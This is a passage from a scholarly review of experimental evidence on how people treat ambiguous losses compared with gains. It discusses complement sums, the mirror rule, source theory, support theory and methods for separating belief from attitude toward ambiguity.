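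In the Osaka survey, by contrast, the average aversion index for losses was negative for both rainfall and the box, so complement sums were below 1 on average.

The table sets out the results by check. The sums for urns are calculated from published averages or, for the bags of chips, medians.

| Source of ambiguity | Loss payment | Small losses against their union | Complement sum, losses | Complement sum, gains |
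|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock indices | real and hypothetical | unlikely losses overweighted, likely ones underweighted | – | – |
| Rainfall, Osaka | hypothetical | parts sum to more, a = 0.95 | below 1 | 0.80 |
| Box of balls, Osaka | hypothetical | parts sum to more, a = 0.73 | below 1 | 0.94 |
| Urns, 30 countries | from endowment | parts sum to more, LA about 0.08 | about 1.07 | about 0.83 |
| Bags of chips | from endowment | no clear difference at the median | 1.05, next to neutral | 0.95, next to neutral |
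| Boxes, American panel | hypothetical | not measured | 0.97 | 0.96 |

### Losses compared with gains

Most theories of ambiguity imply the mirror rule, under which the complement sums for gains and losses add up to 2. Under complete reflection, the two sums are equal. On average, the American panel fits complete reflection. People gave purple a matching probability of 0.482 when they could win and 0.486 when they could lose. Dimmock and colleagues rejected equal average aversion for gains and losses (p < 0.01) but could not reject complete reflection (p = 0.41).

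In the alpha-maxmin model, this requires a different attitude toward ambiguity for losses than for gains. The researchers estimated from the questions about gains that people put a weight of 0.56 on the worst case and considered a range of probabilities 0.40 wide. If the range is equally wide for losses, the average answer implies a weight of about 0.47 on the worst case.

Reflection describes the averages much better than it describes individuals. If each person reversed her attitude, those most averse to ambiguous gains would be the keenest on ambiguous losses, but the correlation between aversion for gains and aversion for losses was positive, at 0.25. Some people may simply have preferred the known box in every question, which would also produce a positive correlation. Even so, nearly equal averages don't show that a typical person treats a gain and a loss on purple alike. Dimmock and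 colleagues mention experiments by Vieider and co-authors and by Kothiyal and co-authors that did find reflection for individuals, so the conflict is unresolved.

The 30-country data fall between the predictions of the mirror rule and complete reflection. For gains, the regression estimates are about 0 for LA and 0.17 for UA. The mirror rule would swap these values for losses, whereas complete reflection would leave them unchanged.

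| | LA | UA |
|---|---|---|
| Gains, observed | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Losses under the mirror rule | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Losses under complete reflection | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Losses, observed | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The students distorted probabilities at the end of the scale that the mirror rule predicts, but only about half as much. In countries where students were more averse to ambiguous gains, they also tended to be more averse to ambiguous losses (a correlation of 0.44, leaving out Cambodia). For insensitivity, the correlation between gains and losses was 0.74. These results suggest that attitudes to gains and losses have a common source with a weaker effect on losses, and they are hard to reconcile with a complete reversal.

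The Osaka survey seems to be the clearest evidence against the mirror rule, but a fixed habit of answering could also produce its result, as could guesses on a badly centred list. The complement sum for rainfall was 0.80 for gains, so under the rule it should have been 1.20 for losses, yet the sum for losses was below 1. A person who switches at a known probability of 0.40 in every list has a complement sum of 0.80 whether she can win or lose. Such a habit is a more plausible explanation in Osaka than elsewhere because so many participants there hardly distinguished between the events.

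The insensitivity index was about 0.09 higher for losses than for gains with both rainfall and the box, but neither difference was significant at the 5 per cent level. These results are compatible with the view that insensitivity reflects a limited grasp of likelihood, which should affect gains and losses equally.

Most decisions outside the laboratory involve both possible gains and possible losses. Kocher and colleagues studied this case in three further groups, where people won or lost €10 depending on the draw. With even chances, 66 per cent preferred the known bet, as people usually do when they can only win, so the possibility of a loss was not enough to remove ambiguity aversion. When the chance of losing was 0.90, 67 per cent preferred the ambiguous bet. When it was 0.10, 58 per cent preferred the ambiguous bet, but the answers to the choice list showed significant ambiguity aversion.

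### Payment and the size of the loss

In the table, complement sums for losses are below 1 when the losses were hypothetical and slightly above 1 when they came out of an endowment. Voorhoeve and colleagues also used an endowment, and their participants' answers showed aversion to ambiguous losses more often than preference for them. Inukai and Takahashi's students are an exception, because their losses were hypothetical but their sums showed no tendency to fall below 1.

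An endowment could have this effect if some people treat losing it as failing to win. Their complement sums for losses would then be above 1 whenever their sums for gains are below 1. Kocher and colleagues acknowledge that such reframing would hide differences between gains and losses in their experiment. Dimmock and colleagues avoided an endowment partly for this reason and partly because people who have just received money may be more willing to gamble with it.

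There is some direct evidence against this explanation. Dimmock and colleagues report that Baillon and Bleichrodt found no significant difference between attitudes to real and hypothetical ambiguous losses. This is more relevant than the earlier comparison by Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon, which involved only known probabilities. It is also stronger evidence than the pattern across the table, where payment varies together with the country, the participants and how the questions were asked. Still, the disputed sums differ from 1 by only a few hundredths, and an experiment could easily miss an effect of that size.

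The American panel and the Osaka survey also offered real money for gains but not for losses, so some of the apparent difference between gains and losses could come from the payments.

The size of a loss also affects how much weight people give to unlikely and likely events. In an experiment at Addis Ababa University, one group of students could lose up to 120 birr from an endowment, and the amounts were twice as large for another group. The 120 birr was worth about €20 in purchasing power, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of a typical participant's monthly spending. With the smaller amounts, students avoided ambiguity about unlikely losses and sought it about likely ones. Doubling the amounts strengthened both tendencies, making students less sensitive to ambiguous probabilities, but did not change their attitudes to known chances of a loss.

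The main analysis left out 32 of the 145 students because their valuations fell as the probability rose. These students were the least sensitive to likelihood, so removing them lowers the measured insensitivity. Including them did not change the conclusions about stakes.

Inukai and Takahashi's students, by contrast, gave much the same answers at every size of loss. The two results are compatible, because Ellsberg's questions concern chances of 1/3 and 2/3, where insensitivity has less effect than near the ends of the scale. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu thought high stakes were necessary for rare events in particular, and their participants could lose a €300 endowment. People may pay little attention to a 1 per cent chance of losing €10, and their answers would then reflect the choice list more than how they treat a rare loss.

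### How much the averages leave out

Even where the average pattern is clear, it predicts individual answers badly. L'Haridon and colleagues modelled how a student's ambiguity premium varied from one loss to another, using the chance of losing and whether it was above one half, and allowed the effects to differ between students. The model explained only 10.5 per cent of the variation. A similar model explained 75 per cent when the students valued losses with known chances.

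Some of this noise comes from the method. An ambiguity premium is the difference between two certainty equivalents, so it contains the errors of both. If two valuations have independent errors with a standard deviation of €2, their difference has a standard deviation of about €2.80, or 0.14 on the probability scale when €20 is at stake. The average premium for losses was 0.034, about a quarter of that. A single comparison would therefore be weak evidence of whether a particular student was averse to ambiguous losses, although thousands of comparisons together can reveal a small average effect.

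Matching probabilities avoid the subtraction, but they still vary widely between people. In the American panel, the standard deviation of the matching probability for a loss on purple was about 0.20. Someone one standard deviation above the average would have a complement sum of 1.37, and someone one below would have 0.57. These differences are many times larger than the gap between the panel's average sum of 0.97 and the 1 that additivity requires. Contradictory answers to the check questions show that part of the spread is error. Another part may come from people who expected unusually many or few purple balls.

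## Separating belief from attitude

A matching probability comes from a choice, so it reflects both how likely a person thinks a loss is and how she responds to not knowing its probability. If her matching probabilities are not additive, the cause could be her beliefs, her attitude to ambiguity, or errors that pull answers towards the middle of the scale.

### One set of answers, two readings

Suppose a person who may lose €20 on a stock index gives these answers:

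| Event | Matching probability | Matching probability of the complement | Additive belief that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| the index falls | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| it hardly changes | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| it rises | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

On the *belief reading*, her matching probabilities are her beliefs, which are far from additive. Her probabilities for the single events sum to 1.20, and she gives "falls or hardly changes" only 0.45, although the probabilities of its parts sum to 0.70.

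On the *attitude reading*, she holds the additive beliefs in the last column (exactly 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9), and her response to ambiguity turns each belief p into

m = 0.25 + 0.45p.

This gives 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 for a fall and 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65 for its complement, which has a belief of 8/9. The other four answers also fit exactly.

The exact fit is weaker evidence than it seems. If beliefs are additive and the conversion is a straight line, every complement sum equals twice the intercept plus the slope, here 0.95. Conversely, whenever the three complement sums are equal, a researcher can calculate a line that fits. Its intercept is the sum of the single events minus the complement sum (1.20 − 0.95 = 0.25), and its slope is the complement sum minus twice the intercept (0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45). So the attitude reading with a straight line requires only equal complement sums, a positive slope, and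 beliefs between 0 and 1. The belief reading predicts nothing about the six answers without a theory of how beliefs form.

The readings imply the same choices about this index, but different choices once the ambiguity disappears. Suppose she values known risks at their average cost, and an analyst she trusts tells her that the chance of a fall is exactly what she already believed. If she believed 0.30, she will still treat the loss like a known chance of 0.30 and pay up to €6 to insure the €20. If she believed 0.11, she will now treat it like a known chance of 0.11 and pay only up to about €2.20.

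### What the attitude reading assumes

A researcher who prefers the attitude reading has to assume that one set of additive probabilities lies behind all of the person's choices about the index, and that she converts them in the same way for every event. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2011), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, turned this into a method. They divide uncertainty into *sources*, groups of events that the same mechanism generates, such as changes in one stock index or draws from one urn. A source is *uniform* for a person if her preferences among bets on it depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes. The weight of an event is then

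W(E) = w_S(P(E)),

where P is additive and w_S, the source function, may differ from one source to another. Setting this equal to the weight w(m) of a known probability gives

m(E) = w⁻¹(w_S(P(E))).

In the example, this combined function is the straight line.

The experimenter can find P without asking anyone for a number by looking for exchangeable events, which are events whose outcomes a person would not mind swapping. She might split the possible index changes at the point where the person does not mind which side the money depends on. Each side then has a probability of 1/2. Splitting each half in the same way gives quarters, and so on. Ambiguity does not affect the comparison because both sides come from the same source. These probabilities are additive by construction, so the evidence for them has to come from further checks, such as whether two quarters from different halves are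 also exchangeable.

Ellsberg's urn shows how the assumption can fail. The cautious person from the first section has matching probabilities for losses of 0.40 for blue and 0.75 for "red or green". These exceed the known chances of 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "blue or green". If a single increasing function converted additive beliefs about all three colours into these values, blue would have to be more likely than red by the first comparison and less likely by the second, which is Ellsberg's original contradiction. If a student's answers in the two-question test are free of error, choosing A with D therefore rules out the attitude reading for the urn as a whole. She treats the urn's known and unknown chances differently.

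In *Source Theory* (2023; journal version 2025), Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues derived the method from axioms about preferences. They prove that, under some technical conditions, a source is uniform exactly when the person is equally averse and insensitive to ambiguity throughout it. One easily checked part of the condition is that if two events from the source are equally good to bet on, their complements must be too.

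They illustrate the theory with one participant from the 2011 experiment, who bet on the French CAC 40 share index. His or her choices passed a test of uniformity, and the fitted curve for matching probabilities is

m = exp(−1.17 × (−ln p)^0.32).

| Additive probability p | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probability m | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

According to this curve, two events with a probability of 0.10 each have matching probabilities that sum to 0.43, while their union has a matching probability of only 0.26. The matching probabilities of complementary events sum to 0.78 when the events have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, and to 0.71 when both have a probability of 0.50. Perfectly additive subjective probabilities can therefore produce non-additive matching probabilities and, because the curve bends, unequal complement sums.

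Calling these probabilities beliefs is a further step. Baillon and colleagues allow that P "may merely be a mathematical device without any particular interpretation", and describe it as what the person's Bayesian twin would believe. A person's choices may fit a 0.11 chance of a fall even if she has never thought of that probability.

Both works also cover only gains. Applying the attitude reading to losses requires assuming that P is the same whether a person can win or lose, so that only the source function changes. A researcher can test part of this assumption by checking whether the point that splits the index changes into two equally good halves for a prize also splits them into two equally bad halves for a loss. If the two points differ, P depends on whether the person can win or lose, and the attitude reading loses its main advantage.

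### Event weights for gains and losses

Abdellaoui, Vossmann and Weber (2005), in *Choice-Based Elicitation and Decomposition of Decision Weights for Gains and Losses*, measured event weights for both gains and losses, then split each weight into two parts. They assumed prospect theory but no particular formula for utility or the weights.

They began with utility, using the *tradeoff method*. Suppose a person finds these two options equally bad:

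- lose €100 if the index falls, and €60 otherwise
- lose €150 if the index falls, and €20 otherwise

The extra €50 she loses on a fall offsets the €40 she saves otherwise. If she is also indifferent between losing €150 on a fall or €60 otherwise and losing €210 on a fall or €20 otherwise, an extra €60 on a fall offsets the same saving. Going from a loss of €150 to one of €210 therefore hurts her as much as going from €100 to €150. The weight of a fall is the same in both comparisons, so it cancels. The experimenter can continue this way to map her utility without knowing how likely she thinks a fall is.

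Certainty equivalents then give the weights. If risking a €200 loss on a fall is as bad as losing €60 for sure, and the first stage showed that losing €60 feels 0.35 times as bad as losing €200, the weight of a fall is 0.35.

In the last step, the researchers used further choices to split each weight into a choice-based probability and the person's weighting of that probability. Under prospect theory, the choice-based probability is the event's matching probability. The term can mislead because the 2011 paper also uses it, but for probabilities that come from exchangeable events and are additive by construction, while the 2005 probabilities need not be additive.

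Abdellaoui and colleagues found bounded subadditivity in the event weights and the choice-based probabilities, meaning that lower and upper additivity (LA and UA) were positive for both. Distorted weighting of known probabilities therefore cannot account for all of the non-additivity in the event weights. But the choice-based probabilities still combine belief with attitude to ambiguity, so their subadditivity doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

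The researchers' working paper, Abdellaoui, Voßmann and Weber (2002), *An Experimental Analysis of Decision Weights in Cumulative Prospect Theory under Uncertainty*, also reports systematic differences between event weights for gains and losses. These differences do not imply that matching probabilities differ. With the functions that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992, a known probability of 0.40 has a weight of 0.37 for a gain and 0.39 for a loss. Someone whose matching probability is 0.40 in both cases would have different event weights but the same complement sum.

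### Beliefs that people state

An obvious way to learn someone's beliefs is to ask. If the person in the example says how likely she thinks each index change is, a researcher could use her answers to work out how much of the non-additivity comes from her beliefs and how much from her attitude.

| Stated for fall, no change, rise | Sum | What would explain her choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 1.20 | belief alone |
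| 0.19, 0.37, 0.54 | 1.10 | some of each |
| 0.11, 0.33, 0.56 | 1.00 | attitude alone |

The trouble is that stated probabilities are often non-additive themselves. The leading account of why is Tversky and Koehler (1994), *Support Theory*. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which stands for the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability that A holds rather than B is

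P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Swapping A and B gives a second fraction with the same denominator, so the judged probabilities of an event and its complement always sum to 1. But a general description usually has less support than a list of its parts. For example, "death due to an accident" brings less to mind than "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident".

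Suppose "falls", "hardly changes" and "rises" each have a support of 1, and "does not fall" has 1.5 instead of 2. The judged probability of a fall is then 1/2.5 = 0.40, and that of no fall is 0.60. If the same holds for the other two events, the probabilities of the three single events sum to 1.20, while those of each event and its complement sum to 1. The aversion index b is 0, but the insensitivity index a is 0.40, even though this person has only judged probabilities and has no attitude to ambiguity.

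Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both predictions. Judged probabilities were complementary for two alternatives and subadditive for finer divisions. The judged probability of an event rose when the researchers unpacked it into its parts, and fell when they unpacked the alternative. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, explain that people judging one of several possibilities lump the others together as a "residual", which under support theory reduces the support for those others.

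Rewording a loss can help tell the two readings apart. "You lose if the index does not fall" and "you lose if the index hardly changes or rises" describe the same event with the same ambiguity. On the attitude reading, both should have the same matching probability. Under support theory, listing the parts raises the support in the example from 1.5 to 2, and the judged probability from 0.60 to 0.67. If the matching probabilities rise by a similar amount, belief accounts for at least part of the non-additivity.

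However, complementary judgements do not always sum to 1. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz documented superadditive judgements, which sum to less than 1, in 1999. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 1 for pairs of complementary events, and proposed an extension of support theory to allow for this. Superadditive beliefs matter for losses because they can look like an attitude to ambiguity that reverses between gains and losses. Suppose someone knows so little about two foreign companies that she gives each a probability of only 0.40 of outperforming the other, with ties impossible. If she has no attitude to ambiguity, her matching probability for each event is 0.40, for both prizes and losses. The two probabilities sum to 0.80 in both cases, and an analyst would conclude that she avoids ambiguous gains and seeks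 ambiguous losses.

This explanation would fit the American panel's nearly equal sums for gains and losses as well as complete reflection does. It is less plausible for that panel, though, because people tend to split the probability evenly when a box has two colours.

### The two-stage model

In *A Belief-Based Account of Decision under Uncertainty*, Fox and Tversky (1998) connected stated beliefs to choices with a two-stage model. A person first judges the probability of an event and then transforms that probability with a weighting function, as Kilka and Weber (2001) describe it in *What Determines the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function under Uncertainty?* Fox and Tversky took the judgement from support theory and the weighting function from choices about known risks.

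This has a strong consequence for matching probabilities. If the same function w applies to judged and known probabilities, then w(m(E)) = w(P(E)), so

m(E) = P(E).

If the matching probability is taken as the judged probability, any non-additivity belongs to belief. Source theory instead keeps the subjective probability P additive and attributes all the non-additivity to the source function.

The person in the first table does not quite fit the two-stage model with support theory, because her complements sum to 0.95 instead of 1. A gap that small could be measurement error. A sum of 1.15 or 0.80 that persisted across repeated questions would be harder to explain without an attitude to ambiguity or some departure from support theory. The two-stage model also does not easily explain why basketball fans, according to Tversky and Fox, avoid ambiguity in Ellsberg's urns but seek it in basketball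 games. Separate source functions can produce both preferences, which a general habit of judgement cannot easily do.

The fairest test compares a person's stated and matching probabilities for the same losses. If the stated probabilities account for the matching ones up to random error, attitude toward ambiguity isn't needed to explain them. If the stated probabilities are closer to additive than the matching ones, attitude explains the remaining difference. But the test works only if stated probabilities measure only belief, which is doubtful when the event would be bad for the person.

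### Whether a loss seems more likely because it is a loss

Elke Weber argued in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (1994) that people adjust for the consequences of being wrong. Underestimating the chance that a dam will fail, for example, is worse than overestimating it by the same amount. Suppose a person thinks the chance of a loss could be anything between 0.20 and 0.60, with every value equally likely, and an underestimate is three times as bad for her as an equal overestimate. Her best single estimate is 0.50, because she thinks there is a 75 per cent probability that the true chance is lower. If the loss would instead follow from the complementary event, whose chance lies between 0.40 and 0.80, her best estimate is 0.70. The two estimates sum to 1.20, although her average beliefs, 0.40 and 0.60, sum to 1.

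With a prize, overestimating may be the worse mistake. If it is three times as bad as underestimating, her estimates become 0.30 and 0.50, which sum to 0.80. Her stated probabilities then look exactly like those of someone who dislikes ambiguity, and treating them as pure belief would leave the attitude out of the analysis.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*, gave participants an objective representation of an event's probability. When people could control the event, participants judged it more likely if its consequences were extremely bad than if they were fairly neutral. The researchers, like Weber, attribute this to some errors having worse consequences than others, not to a direct effect of dread on belief.

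Two later papers propose other mechanisms. Vosgerau (2010), in *How Prevalent Is Wishful Thinking?*, argues that having a stake in an outcome arouses people, and they mistake the arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. This should make both good and bad outcomes seem more likely than neutral ones. Bilgin (2012), in *Losses Loom More Likely than Gains*, argues that people judge losses more likely because they readily imagine them. Complement sums could exceed 1 for gains as well as losses on Vosgerau's account, whereas Bilgin's implies higher sums for losses than for gains.

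These papers test whether the same event seems more likely when its consequences are worse, not whether probabilities for losses are additive. Suppose a person thinks the index has a 0.40 chance of falling, but raises this to 0.45 when she would lose money on a fall. She also raises the chance of no fall from 0.60 to 0.65 when that would lose her money. Her two probabilities for losses then sum to 1.10, although her original probabilities sum to 1.

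| Bet | Stated for a fall | Stated for no fall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| she loses on a fall | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| she loses on no fall | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Her beliefs are additive under either bet. But an experimenter who elicits matching probabilities moves the loss from the event to its complement between questions, and so gets 0.45 and 0.65, which sum to 1.10. The experimenter could detect this by asking for both probabilities under each bet. Asking only about the event that brings the loss would not reveal why the sum exceeds 1.

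The bias would cancel in a matching question if it affected known probabilities just as much. Harris and colleagues found an effect with an objectively presented probability, which suggests that some of the bias might cancel. An adjustment for the consequences of error would not, because there is no error to guard against when the experimenter states that the chance is exactly 0.40.

### Eliciting a range instead of a number

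The belief and attitude readings both give each event one number, but a person may have only a range in mind. The six answers about the stock index are also consistent with ranges. Suppose she thinks the chance of a fall is between 0.05 and 0.60, of little change between 0.15 and 0.70, and of a rise between 0.25 and 0.80. If she weights the highest chance of losing by 0.45 and the lowest by 0.55, her matching probabilities are again 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and those for the complements also fit.

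*Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, 2024) objects that methods like those of source theory assume precise probabilities in just the situations where people are least likely to have them. It also shows that matching probabilities cannot recover the range of probabilities a person has in mind, because two matching probabilities cannot determine three unknowns: the two ends of the range and the weight α she gives the worst case. In the paper's example, a person can win by drawing a yellow chip from a bag of yellow and green chips, and her matching probabilities are 0.66 for yellow and 0.26 for green. She may think the chance of yellow is between 0.50 and 0.90 and have an α of 0.6, but a range of 0.65 to 0.75 with an α of 0.9 yields the same matching probabilities.

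They solve this by matching the event with an urn whose contents are partly unknown. The urn holds red and blue balls, and the participant knows only the minimum share of each colour. If at least 50 per cent are red and at least 10 per cent are blue, the chance of red lies between 0.50 and 0.90. The experimenter varies the two minimums until the participant is indifferent between betting on yellow and betting on red, and between betting on green and betting on blue.

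They used only prizes, but the algebra works for losses. Let the person's range for a loss on E run from l to u, and the urn's range for red from r to s. Being indifferent between losing on E and losing on red means that

αs + (1 − α)r = αu + (1 − α)l.

Being indifferent between losing on the complement and losing on blue simplifies to

αr + (1 − α)s = αl + (1 − α)u.

Adding the equations gives r + s = l + u, and subtracting them gives

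(2α − 1)(s − r) = (2α − 1)(u − l).

Unless α is exactly one half, the urn's range must equal hers, and the experimenter does not need to know α.

Abdellaoui and colleagues tried the method on 233 students in three experiments. In one, 101 students saw the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws from a bag, a quarter or half of them green. The ranges inferred from their choices varied with both the share of green chips and the number of draws, and were usually consistent with the objective probabilities. Students in this experiment also stated some ranges directly. These were similar on the whole, but tended to be wider than the inferred ranges when there was plenty of information. The other two experiments concerned winter temperatures in Paris and Sydney and test scores at a French business school. In both, the vast majority of students had ranges instead of single numbers in mind, and the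 ranges were narrower when students had more information or the quantity was more predictable.

The α of about 0.47 inferred from Dimmock and colleagues' panel assumes that people consider an equally wide range of probabilities for gains and losses. Applied to losses, the method could test this assumption. If the ranges are equally wide, the difference between gains and losses would lie in attitude. Otherwise, belief would account for some of it.

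The method is least precise for people whose α is near one half, and the average α for losses seems to be close to that. If α is 0.47, then 2α − 1 is −0.06, so an error of 0.01 in the difference between the two equations changes the estimated width of the range by 0.17. If α is 0.7, the same error changes it by only 0.025. The search procedure also assumes that α is above one half, so it would need to be changed for people who seek ambiguity about losses.

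A deeper problem is that the method assumes a person has the same α for the event and the urn, while source theory was developed because people treat different sources of uncertainty differently. If the person who thinks the chance of yellow is between 0.50 and 0.90 has an α of 0.6 for the bag but 0.9 for the partly known urn, she will match yellow with an urn whose range is 0.65 to 0.75. The experimenter will then mistake her attitude to urns for a precise belief about the bag.

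Varying how much information participants have would provide a check that relies less on this assumption. In the alpha-maxmin model, complement sums deviate from 1 in proportion to the width of the range. If participants could lose money on bags from which they had seen 4, 20 or 100 draws, their complement sums should move closer to 1 as their ranges narrowed. If the sums did not change, imprecise beliefs would explain them poorly.
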